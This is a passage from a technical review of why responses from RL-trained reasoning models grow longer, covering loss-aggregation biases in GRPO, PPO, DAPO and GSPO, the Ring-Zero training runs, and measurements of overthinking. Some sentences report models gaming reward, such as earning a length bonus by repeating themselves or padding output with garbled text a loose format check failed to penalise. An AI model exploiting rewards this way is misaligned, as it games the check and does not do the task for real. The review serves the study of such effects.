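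*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared models whose training differed only in how it controlled length. Accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The most common answer across many samples kept getting more accurate, however, so longer reasoning must also have made individual answers scatter more. The verifier grades individual responses, so the reward stops favouring length once the added scatter outweighs the improvement in the most common answer.

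Adding a reward for length tests more directly whether rewarding correctness alone is enough to make responses longer. Ye and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models with PPO, first rewarding only correct answers. Responses from Qwen2.5-7B grew longer on mathematics but not on programming, and those from Llama-3.1-8B did not grow on mathematics. With a small bonus for length, Qwen's programming responses and Llama's mathematics responses also grew, and Llama began to backtrack and verify its work. In some other cases, the models earned the bonus by repeating themselves. All these runs included the KL penalty, which implicitly penalises length, so a modest gain in accuracy from longer reasoning may have been too small to offset it.

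Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, tried to lengthen responses without adding repetition. They penalised answers shorter than a target length only if they were wrong, setting the target somewhat above the model's initial length for that problem. They separately penalised repeated phrases. Across several Qwen3 and Llama models, accuracy on reasoning benchmarks was on average 4.4% higher than with standard training. Under standard training, a Qwen3 model's responses also grew, but a rising share of their text was repetition.

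This suggests that a reward for correctness can leave useful reasoning undeveloped. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sampling, because the update can only reinforce responses that the model writes. If a model has at least a 0.1% chance of stopping at every token, fewer than 1% of its responses reach 5,000 tokens, and a method that needs that many tokens will rarely earn a reward. In practice this chance varies, and a model seldom stops in the middle of a calculation, so long responses may be much more common than this bound implies. The experiment also changed length and repetition together, so the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to length alone.

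## How much of the growth comes from the way the loss is computed?

A reward for correct answers often doesn't determine response length, so a weak effect of the training code can. One such effect comes from loss aggregation, the rule for combining the loss terms of individual tokens into one training loss. Some rules give a token in a long response less weight than a token in a short one. When researchers removed this difference, responses still grew while the model was improving, but in some runs they stopped growing after the improvement slowed.

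### Three rules for adding up the tokens

The term for one token is the advantage of its response, multiplied by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it, subject to clipping. Let *S* be the sum of these terms over a response of |*o*| tokens. GRPO divides each response's sum by its length and then averages over the *G* responses in a group:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|o_1|} + \dots + \frac{S_G}{|o_G|}\right)$$

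Liu and colleagues replaced each response's own length with a constant *C*, such as the token cap. They called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right":

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{C} + \dots + \frac{S_G}{C}\right)$$

Their version also leaves the standard deviation out of the advantage. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, instead divide by the number of tokens in the whole group:

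$$J_{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{|o_1| + \dots + |o_G|}$$

Suppose a group has four responses, one right and one wrong at each of two lengths, and *C* is 10,000. The table gives each token's weight in the update, in millionths.

| Response | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +250 | +12.5 | +45.5 |
| Right, 10,000 tokens | +25 | +12.5 | +45.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −250 | −12.5 | −45.5 |
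| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −25 | −12.5 | −45.5 |

Only comparisons within a column matter, because the learning rate and the optimizer set the overall scale. GRPO penalizes each token of the long wrong response a tenth as much as each token of the short wrong one. It also reinforces each token of the long right response a tenth as much as each token of the short right one. The other two rules weight every token equally across all four responses.

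DAPO's rule keeps a weak form of the bias, because a longer response raises the divisor for its group. If one wrong response in a group of 16 grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens while the others stay at 1,000, its penalty per token falls by 36%, compared with 90% under GRPO.

PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every training text fills a context of the same length and the divisor is therefore constant. So longer responses in early PPO replications do not rule out the loss as a cause.

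### Longer wrong answers, shorter right ones

Dividing a response's update by its length has the same effect as dividing its advantage by its length. Suppose half of the responses to a question are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1. One response has reached a point from which only 20% of continuations end in a correct answer, so its expected advantage is −0.6. The average weight on each token is −0.0006 if the response stops at 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00006 if it stops at 10,000. The update therefore favours continuing, even if the extra text doesn't make a correct answer more likely.

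From a point where 80% of continuations succeed, the expected advantage is +0.6, and the same division favours stopping early. At 50%, it favours neither stopping nor continuing. The division therefore has no fixed effect on average length. It lengthens responses that are more likely to fail than others to the same question and shortens those that are more likely to succeed. This happens even if the model doesn't explicitly estimate its chances, as long as some text tends to come before wrong answers, because the update changes the probability of stopping after that text.

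Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using MATH questions and a reward of 1 or 0. Response length rose along with the reward under both losses. It kept rising under GRPO after the reward began to level off, but this late growth largely disappeared under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong responses were much shorter.

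Dividing by length would produce that pattern, but Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. If one response in a group of 16 is right, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 for a right response in a group where half are right. Without that division, the two advantages are 0.94 and 0.5. If the rare right answers to hard questions tend to be long, removing the extra weight could itself slow the growth, and the experiment does not separate the two changes.

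In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested the role of wrong responses by leaving them out of training. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. When they trained only on right responses, length stayed roughly constant. When they trained on both right and wrong responses, or used GRPO, wrong responses first got shorter and then much longer, while right ones grew only slightly.

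The growth evidently depended on training against wrong answers. It is less clear whether it also depended on the division by length, because the comparison changed which responses were used in training, not how the loss averaged them. The growth was also not clearly wasteful. The model trained on both right and wrong responses solved 66% of the puzzles, compared with 54% for the one trained only on right responses, though in a smaller model of 0.5 billion parameters, training only on right responses did better.

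*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect support. It trained models on only correct or only incorrect responses, then tested them on AIME 2024 with a limit of 8,192 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on incorrect responses scored 5.3 percentage points lower than under a much higher limit, and one trained on correct responses scored 3.8 points lower. For 7-billion-parameter models, the drops were 3.9 and 1.3 points. Training on incorrect responses seems to leave a model more dependent on long outputs.

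### Why a negative reward delays stopping under PPO

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO lengthens responses whenever the reward is mostly negative. The argument concerns how PPO spreads the reward over the tokens. At each token it computes an error δ, the amount by which the outcome differs from the value function's prediction *V*:

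$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here *s* is the text so far and *r* is the reward, which is zero until the last token. The advantage of a token is the sum of the errors from that token onwards, with each later error multiplied by another factor of λ:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the prediction hardly changes from one token to the next. Then the only sizeable error comes at the end, where it is *R* = *r* − *V*, the final reward minus the last prediction. A token *k* places before the end gets an advantage of about λ^*k* · *R*. Over a long response of *T* tokens, these advantages add up to *R*(1 + λ + λ² + …), or about *R*/(1 − λ). The code averages over the tokens and reverses the sign, so

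$$L_{\text{avg}} \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With the common setting λ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − λ) is 20. If *R* is −0.5, the average loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. A longer response has a lower loss when *R* is negative, and a shorter one does when *R* is positive.

The theorem's error bound depends on how much the prediction changes per token and does not shrink as the response gets longer, so for long responses it could exceed the main term. But the small changes in prediction largely cancel when added up. If the prediction changes little over the first hundred or so tokens, the result is approximately the same formula, with the prediction at the start of the response in place of the one at the end. The 1/*T* scaling is therefore more robust than the bound suggests.

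To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on four olympiad problems. They chose problems that the model never solved even in extensive sampling, so the reward was always −0.5. Responses got longer, within a limit of 20,000 tokens, and the loss fell as they did. They call this direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth.

The falling loss is weak evidence, because *T* is in the denominator and the loss would fall no matter what made the responses longer. The growth itself is more informative because no response was ever correct, so greater accuracy cannot have caused it. However, the run used only one model and four problems.

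### Does a lower loss mean a push towards length?

An optimizer changes the probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of sampled responses, rather than searching for the response length that gives the lowest loss. The direction of the update depends on the gradient, so the value of the loss can be misleading about how length will change.

Fatemi and colleagues make this mistake when they object to Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO. They point out that a longer response increases both the sum of the token terms and the length that divides it. That is correct for the value of the loss, which at the start of an update is minus the advantage at any length. But each token's share of the gradient is still the advantage divided by the length, as in the table of weights. They use the same factor in their own theorem to conclude that the shorter of two correct responses usually gets the stronger reinforcement.

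They also prove that when the advantage is negative, GRPO's loss falls if the stop token becomes less likely. The same is true of every other token in a wrong response, and making one of those less likely makes stopping slightly more likely. For example, a model that stops with probability 0.001 at every token produces an average of 999 other tokens before each stop token. If every response has the same negative advantage, the update from the stop token makes stopping less likely, and the update from each other token makes it more likely by about a thousandth as much. Without division by length, the two effects cancel exactly.

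Dividing by length upsets this balance because it gives more weight to short responses, where the stop token makes up a larger share of the tokens. In this example, the other tokens then offset only about a seventh of the push against stopping, so the net push is towards longer responses, as Liu and colleagues say.

PPO with λ below 1 also pushes towards longer responses, even without the division. If *R* is −0.5 and λ is 0.95, the stop token gets the full −0.5, a token 50 places earlier gets −0.04 and one 100 places earlier gets −0.003. The tokens that continued the text now offset only about 2% of the push against stopping. Writing more shrinks the penalty on the current token by moving the end of the response further from it, much as a discount factor shrinks a later reward. Fatemi and colleagues are therefore right about PPO, although the loss value alone does not prove it.

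The push also weakens as the value function improves. If the value function learns to predict −0.5 for problems that the model always fails, *R* approaches zero. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on changes to the value function keeps its prediction between zero and the true value, so *R* stays negative but may get close to zero.

GRPO behaves very differently from PPO on problems the model never solves. When every response in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero, and only the KL penalty remains. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems, and its responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are common. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in a widely used set of 40,000 mathematics questions, and only 47% of the problems produced both right and wrong answers. Problems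 that a model always fails can therefore drive growth under PPO but not directly under GRPO.

On problems that the model sometimes solved, responses got shorter under both algorithms. Fatemi and colleagues used three sets of four AIME problems, with average success rates of 16% to 38% before training, and in each set length fell as accuracy rose. They then trained the model with PPO on eight MATH problems. Across four benchmarks, its average response shrank from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. All of that gain came from a multiple-choice science test, and accuracy on the three mathematics benchmarks fell by one to three points. The model's responses were long before training and left much to cut, so these runs provide little evidence about base models, whose responses start short.

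### Ring-Zero and the opposite result

Tang and colleagues compared two ways of computing the loss on a 104-billion-parameter version of their trillion-parameter model. One was a token-level loss, which sums the loss over all tokens without dividing by response length, and the other averaged the loss within each response. Responses became much longer with the token-level loss and stayed about the same length with the average. The team therefore used the token-level loss in the first stage of training the trillion-parameter model, to draw out long reasoning from a base model that wrote short responses.

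The same stage produced the "length inertia" on questions that the model already answered correctly on its first try. Tang and colleagues attribute it to the token-level loss, which they say gives more credit to longer responses and so makes writing more a safe way to collect reward. But the model gets one reward per response, rather than one per token. A longer response produces a larger gradient, but if the response is wrong, that gradient makes it less likely.

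The easy questions also contribute little to training, since a group in which every answer is right produces no update from correctness. Much of the growth on them therefore probably came from a habit the model acquired on harder questions. The comparison of token caps fits this explanation, since Tang and colleagues report that the larger cap lengthened responses across all problems, not just those that needed more work.

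The format rule also had a large effect. A loose version checked only that the reasoning was between tags. Length rose quickly while the reward stayed flat, because the model kept generating garbled text without stopping after it gave its answer. The rule didn't penalize this extra text, and a right answer reinforced it along with the rest of the response. The runaway text disappeared under a stricter version, which also required tags around the answer and an end token immediately after them.

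After the first stage, Tang and colleagues tried to remove the excess. For each question they kept the shortest correct trace, had the model delete the parts it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. Much of the deleted text was evidently unnecessary, although training only on correct traces may account for some of the gain. They then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning, this time averaging the loss within each response, to improve the model without another unchecked rise in length. Accuracy rose to 92.5%.

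In the last stage, the model learned three modes with different length limits, and a system prompt selects between them.

| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

HMMT is another mathematics competition for high-school students. Moving from the low to the medium mode raised scores by about 22 points on each test. Moving from medium to high added more than twice as many tokens as the first step but raised scores by only 0.6 and 4.3 points on the two tests. In this model, some length is clearly useful, but the benefit per token falls steeply. Training all three modes together also kept the high mode's accuracy slightly below that of the previous stage.

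Tang and colleagues also compared the model's traces with those of four other reasoning models. On AIME problems that all five solved, the model used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any other, and a judge model rated its traces easier to follow. The comparison used the model after the researchers had shortened its traces, so it does not show that reinforcement learning alone leads to concise reasoning.

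Early in training, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. Training after that point thus made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Longer responses could improve reliability by fitting several attempts into one response, but better choices at each step would have the same effect.

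### Why the same division can lengthen or shorten responses

Ring-Zero's first-stage loss and Dr. GRPO both omit the division by response length. Tang and colleagues describe this as a way to encourage long responses, while Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to prevent excessive growth. Both find that responses grow as the reward rises when the division is omitted, but their results differ when it is included.

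| Source | Model | Length with the division | Length without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Keeps growing after reward slows | Grows with reward, then slows |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | Grows excessively | Grows more steadily |
| Tang and colleagues | Ring-Zero, 104B | Stays flat | Grows strongly |

*DAPO* describes two effects of averaging the loss within each response. The model learns less from good long responses, and the loss fails to penalize gibberish and repetition in bad ones. The first effect should slow growth where long responses are often right, and the second should speed it up where they are mostly wrong. Perhaps the 104-billion-parameter model wrote more long responses worth reinforcing than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This would reconcile the findings, but nobody has tested it on these runs, and the training set-ups also differ in their clipping,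 KL penalty and rewards.

The division does not always keep length flat in Ring-Zero's own set-up, either. When Tang and colleagues compared whole algorithms, responses grew under GRPO, though more slowly than under DAPO and MiniMax's CISPO. They grew very little under a fourth algorithm, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO).

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, explain why GSPO holds length down. GRPO computes a probability ratio for every token, while GSPO computes one for the whole response:

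$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

GSPO computes a ratio for each response by dividing its probability under the current model by its probability when the model sampled it. It then raises the ratio to the power of one over the response's length, so the gradient again contains a division by length. GSPO also clips whole responses. If the ratio moves outside the allowed range, all the response's tokens drop out of the update.

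GSPO drops a correct response from the update when its probability ratio rises too far, and an incorrect one when its ratio falls too far. Practitioners often set a looser limit on rises than on falls, so more incorrect responses are dropped. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones. GSPO therefore strengthens the part of GRPO's length bias that shortens responses.

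In a controlled comparison that changed only the loss used to train the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, responses grew under GRPO and shrank steadily under GSPO. But responses grew under GSPO too when Liu, Yin and colleagues added 17,000 competition-style mathematics problems to the training data. They attribute this growth to the more complex reasoning that these problems require, so a reward for longer reasoning can outweigh the loss's bias toward short correct answers.

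LUSPO multiplies each response's term in the loss by the response's length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. On validation problems, Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 3,940 tokens after training with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the averages were 11,014 and 6,757. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was also higher with LUSPO, at 14.7% against 11.8% for the smaller model and 83.6% against 76.7% for the larger one. Here the bias from dividing by length suppressed length that may well have been useful, but LUSPO also changed how strongly each response counted, so the extra length may not be what raised accuracy.

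### How much growth remains without the bias

Most of the early growth seems to remain when the loss no longer divides by response length. Under Dr. GRPO, length still rose with the reward, and Zeng and colleagues saw growth in nine of ten base models without the division. The part most plausibly due to the loss is the late growth in Liu and colleagues' run, which continued after reward gains had slowed and was concentrated in wrong responses.

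The share of the growth that comes from the loss probably varies between models. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison on Llama-3.2-3B after further pretraining on mathematics. GRPO again raised accuracy and length together, which could be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length, so more of it may have come from the loss. In the GSPO runs, removing the division made responses about 50% to 60% longer. The bias therefore shortens responses in some set-ups, so no single percentage can describe its share of the growth.

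Responses can still grow wastefully when the loss is unbiased. Ring-Zero's responses to questions it could already answer got longer with a loss that doesn't divide by length, and doubling the token cap increased response length far more than reward.

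## How much of the added reasoning is unneeded, and why is it reinforced?

Reasoning models often reach the right answer long before they stop writing. In studies from 2026, the text after that point made up 41% to 93% of a trace, depending on the model and the measurement method. Some of this text is padding, but some protects against errors that the model cannot rule out in advance. Training can reinforce both, because the verifier's score applies to the whole response.

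### What can happen after the right answer

In verbose overthinking, the model keeps reasoning after it could already give the right answer, and its final answer is still right. In one of the traces that Zhai and colleagues collected, DeepSeek-R1 solved a problem about the domain of log *x*², which excludes only *x* = 0. It solved the problem in the first of 86 steps. In the other 85, it derived the same result in about a dozen ways, considered which base the logarithm had and whether the problem meant base *x*, and returned to its original answer.

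In harmful overthinking, the model reaches the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling et al., 2026) describes a counting problem from AIME 2024 on which a model had the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had rechecked the boundary cases and changed its answer to 198, reasoning that it had overcounted.

In degenerate repetition, the model repeats the same text or check over and over. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model. The model correctly worked out that the answer to an AIME 2025 problem was 279, wrote that it should verify this, reached 279 again, and continued until it ran out of tokens. Because it never gave a final answer, a verifier would score the response as wrong.

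A reward for correctness penalizes a lost answer and an endless loop, but not verbose overthinking.

### The truncation test

Zhai and colleagues measured verbose overthinking by cutting traces short. They took a trace that had ended in a correct answer and split it into steps at paragraph breaks and at words such as "So", "Wait" and "Alternatively". They then kept only the first step, inserted the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and asked the same model for a final answer. They repeated this with the first two steps, the first three, and so on. If *N* is the number of steps in the trace, the redundancy ρ is

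$$k^\star = \min\{k \ge 1 : \text{the answer forced after step } k \text{ is correct}\}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{k^\star}{N}$$

In the logarithm example, *k*\* is 1 and *N* is 86, so the redundancy is 98.8%. At the other extreme, one trace on converting a number between bases needed all 45 of its steps, so its redundancy is zero.

The study ran four models on 60 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Each model wrote three responses to each problem, for a total of 2,520 traces, and 1,880 were correct. Zhai and colleagues also gave the same shortened traces to an outside judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model.

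| Model | GSM8K, own answer | GSM8K, outside judge | MATH-500, own answer | MATH-500, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the correct traces. The outside judge usually needed more of the trace, and the gap was largest for Qwen3, at almost 60 points. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading its own style. Qwen3 may also just be better at mathematics than the judge, and so able to finish a problem from less of the trace.

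Redundancy fell as problems got harder. From the easiest to the hardest level of MATH-500, it dropped from 71.5% to 58.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73.1% to 46.1% for the small distilled model. The average number of steps DeepSeek-R1 needed rose from 1.6 to 19.0. Long traces on hard problems therefore contain much more necessary reasoning than traces on easy ones, though a large share of their reasoning still comes after the critical point.

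*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a lower figure from a similar test. Across five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the first step at which a model's trial answer matched its own final answer, right or wrong. For one of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the share was just over half, compared with a redundancy of about 91% in the study by Zhai and colleagues. The share evidently depends heavily on the problems and the details of the test.

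Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps from the middle of traces, which changed the answer for only 0.9% of steps on MATH-500 and 4.1% on GSM8K. These low rates are weaker evidence of padding than they seem, because the rest of the trace still contains whatever the model later concluded from the deleted step. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% of a trace was always enough to recover the answer, presumably because the model had stated it there.

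### Did the model need any reasoning at all?

A model that answers correctly after one reasoning step may have been able to do so without any. Zhai and colleagues always kept at least the first step when they cut the reasoning short, so their test cannot show whether that step solved the problem or contributed nothing.

*Thinking Past the Answer* also tested cutting the reasoning before its first step, so that models answered without any. On several image benchmarks, this hardly changed accuracy. One model scored 79.8% without reasoning and 80.9% with it on VMCBench, a multiple-choice test. Reasoning helped much more on hard text problems, raising Qwen3's accuracy from 37.0% to 55.8% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and from 25.0% to 58.3% on AIME 2025.

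*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found the same contrast over the course of a trace. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, forced answers were highly accurate from the start. On GPQA, their accuracy started much lower and improved gradually. High redundancy on an easy benchmark may therefore reflect what the model knew before it began to reason.

A trace can look like a calculation even when the model already strongly favors an answer. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 had to say which of five students had the greatest average speed. From the first step, it assigned a probability of 0.97 to the right name. It then computed the speeds correctly over ten more steps, and the probability never changed by more than 0.03 from one step to the next.

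### Lucky cuts and useful checks

The truncation test also counts a trace as solved at the first cut that gives the right answer, even if the model was guessing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly at each cut, independently of the others. Its first correct answer would then come after 3.3 steps on average. QwQ-32B's traces on MATH-500 average 46 steps, and at that length the estimated redundancy would be 93%, even though stopping at any given step would succeed only 30% of the time. In practice, answers at neighbouring cuts are far from independent, so the bias is smaller, but it always raises the estimate.

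Cutting traces at a fixed place avoids this bias. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the first half of traces that had ended correctly, they recovered the right answer from only about 75–85% of them. Some of the rest may have needed more than half of their steps, while others may have yielded a right answer at an early cut and a wrong one later.

Later checks can be useful even when they change nothing in a given trace, because there is no way to tell in advance which answers need checking. In practice, though, re-checking may correct few answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reviews work by Kang and colleagues from 2025, which found that reflection mostly confirms the first answer and rarely changes it.

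A better test of padding is whether a model can stop early without knowing the right answer and still be as accurate. Zhai and colleagues tried a simple rule that stopped DeepSeek-R1 when two steps in a row mentioned the same number. It removed 68% of the words but lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate number before the final calculation.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, had more success with the model's internal activations. They measured the probability of each possible answer after every step and found that models often switch in a single step from passing guesses to a stable, high-confidence answer. They trained a small classifier to detect this switch from the activations. Stopping the reasoning at the detected switch shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on accuracy. This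 is stronger evidence of padding than the truncation test, because the method stops only once the answer is stable and does not use the solution. It suggests that up to about half of a trace can be unnecessary in favourable cases, well below the highest redundancy figures.

### How often do models lose a right answer?

*Thinking Past the Answer* counted a response as harmful overthinking if a forced answer was right at some cut but the final answer was wrong. The rates for two models that reason about text were high:

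| Model | Test | Final accuracy | Harmful overthinking | Right at some cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |

On image benchmarks, the rate ranged from about 4% for one model on diagrams to over 20% for another on mathematics. A judge model sorted 4,842 of the harmful image traces by type of error. Most errors were faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and arithmetic was not the main cause for any model on any benchmark. In one of the arithmetic errors that did occur, a model correctly gave an angle as 65°, then wrote that 2*x* = 23° and concluded that *x* = 61°.

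Cuts where the model gives the right answer by chance also inflate these rates. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, and Qwen3's traces on it averaged 126 steps, so a model that wavers between options has many chances to pass through the right one. *Thinking Past the Answer* argues against this explanation because harmful overthinking on the image tasks was more common with free-form answers (24%) than with multiple choice (11%), where guessing is easier. But free-form questions may also be harder and lead to longer traces, and so more cuts. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a blind guess would almost never be right, but a model may still have been weighing the right number against others without having settled on it.

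The last column of the table is an upper limit that no practical method reaches, since stopping at the first right answer requires knowing the right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* also tried stopping image models once their answer had stayed the same for two steps. The average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Models sometimes leave a right answer and later return to it, so an early stop can end the trace while the answer is wrong.

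Zhou, Ling and colleagues also counted how often answers changed, but their counts don't fit their own accuracy figures. On a set of 60 problems, they report 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. This would be a net loss of 55 right answers, yet reported accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. We therefore can't use their counts to estimate how common harmful overthinking is, although their example does illustrate it.

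### Why are long traces more often wrong?

Wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning traces. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found this on three mathematics benchmarks, both for Qwen3-8B itself and when several methods were used to shorten its reasoning. Zhai and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's responses to MATH-500 into tenths by length. Accuracy was about 93% in the third and fourth tenths and 44% in the longest tenth.

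Long responses would be wrong more often than short ones even if length had no effect on accuracy. Suppose a model uses about 1,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 95% of them right, and uses about 8,000 on hard ones and gets 30% right. Its long responses will be wrong far more often, but shortening them would not help. A token cap strengthens this pattern because it cuts off only long responses.

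*Thinking Past the Answer* reports that after a model first reached a right answer, the probability that it was still right fell to about 20% over the next 100 steps. The same selection affects this result, because a model that writes another 100 steps was probably unsure or working on a hard problem.

Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) made this comparison for models before any further training. On easy questions, accuracy was high at almost any length, and on the hardest it was low at every length. Length mattered mainly on questions the model could sometimes solve, where accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of correct responses and lower for shorter or longer responses.

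Difficulty thus accounts for much of the overall pattern, but not all of it. The remaining peak is hard to interpret, partly because the comparison measured each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question. When a question has only a few correct responses, their lengths are necessarily close to their own average, so the measurement may produce some of the peak. Even among responses to the same question, some may be long because the model was already struggling.

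Lee and colleagues instead compared responses of similar length. They had the Nvidia model write 32 responses to each AIME 2024 problem and sorted them into five groups by length. In the shortest group, wrong responses recomputed the same numbers about three times as often per 100 words as right ones (14.6 vs. 4.9). Circular recomputation is therefore a sign of failure even among responses of similar length. But this comparison mixes problems of different difficulty, so it doesn't show that the recomputation caused the errors.

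### One score for the whole response

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, including the tokens that come after the answer. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, make this explicit by splitting the update at the first sentence that contains the correct answer, again called *k*\*. Leaving out clipping and the division by length, the update from one response is approximately

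$$g \approx A\left[\sum_{s \le k^\star} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(t_s \mid q, t_{<s}) + \sum_{s > k^\star} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(t_s \mid q, t_{<s})\right]$$

where *t* with index *s* is the *s*-th sentence of the trace. The left-hand sum covers the reasoning that led to the answer and the right-hand sum covers everything after it. The same *A* multiplies both, so a successful response makes its later re-checking more likely too.

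Sharing the credit leads to systematic growth in re-checking only if re-checking helps at least some of the time, because equally accurate responses earn the same average reward with or without it.

Suppose a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, and the model re-checks its answer in half of its responses. Re-checking corrects a third of the wrong answers and never makes a right one wrong, so it raises accuracy to 80%. The average reward across all responses is 0.75. Responses with re-checking average 0.05 above that and responses without it 0.05 below, so training makes re-checking more common. But in 70 of every 80 successful responses with re-checking, the first answer was already right, so seven out of eight reinforced checks did not affect whether the answer was correct.

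If a model could detect when its first answer was wrong, it would learn to re-check only then. Otherwise, it will learn to re-check habitually and may do so even on easy questions, as Ring-Zero perhaps did.

Wei and colleagues looked for this effect in a run like R1-Zero's, training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and a reward for correctness and format. They used a program to extract candidate answers from each sentence of a trace and record the first sentence containing the correct one. They then counted words related to verification before and after that sentence.

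The amount of reasoning before and after the model first reached the answer rose during training, as did accuracy on AIME 2024. The increase before the answer could reflect useful checks, while the increase after it looks more like overthinking. In one example, a word problem whose answer is 204 minutes, the model early in training worked out the time as 3 hours and 24 minutes but failed to convert it correctly. Midway through training, it converted the time and gave 204. Late in training, it gave 204, added another verification and gave 204 again.

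Wei and colleagues also found that successful responses repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful responses to the same question. The difference was slight at the start of training, and they suggest that GRPO amplified it. That is possible, but repetition may be a result of success rather than a cause. A response that reaches its final answer early has more room to repeat it than one that keeps switching between answers. If stopping instead of repeating the answer would have succeeded just as often, the GRPO update would not favour repetition on average.

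### Editing out the text after the answer

Dynamic rollout editing changes which responses the update favours. For each question, the model writes four responses, and the software tries to make a shorter version of each. Starting at the first correct answer, it looks for a sentence after which the model can end its reasoning with the same answer. It deletes the rest of the reasoning, has the model rewrite its final response, and keeps the edit only if the result is still correct. This worked for 87% of the responses.

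An accepted edit scores 1, a correct original scores 0 and a wrong response scores −1. If all four originals are correct and all four edits are accepted, the edits get an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from those four originals because their rewards would be equal. The method therefore encourages the model to stop on questions where a correctness reward alone would not.

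The negative advantage would also penalize the useful reasoning that an original response shares with its edit, so Wei and colleagues exclude that reasoning from the loss. When they stopped excluding it, the reasoning before the answer shrank the most and accuracy later fell. This shows that scoring the whole response can discourage useful steps along with useless ones.

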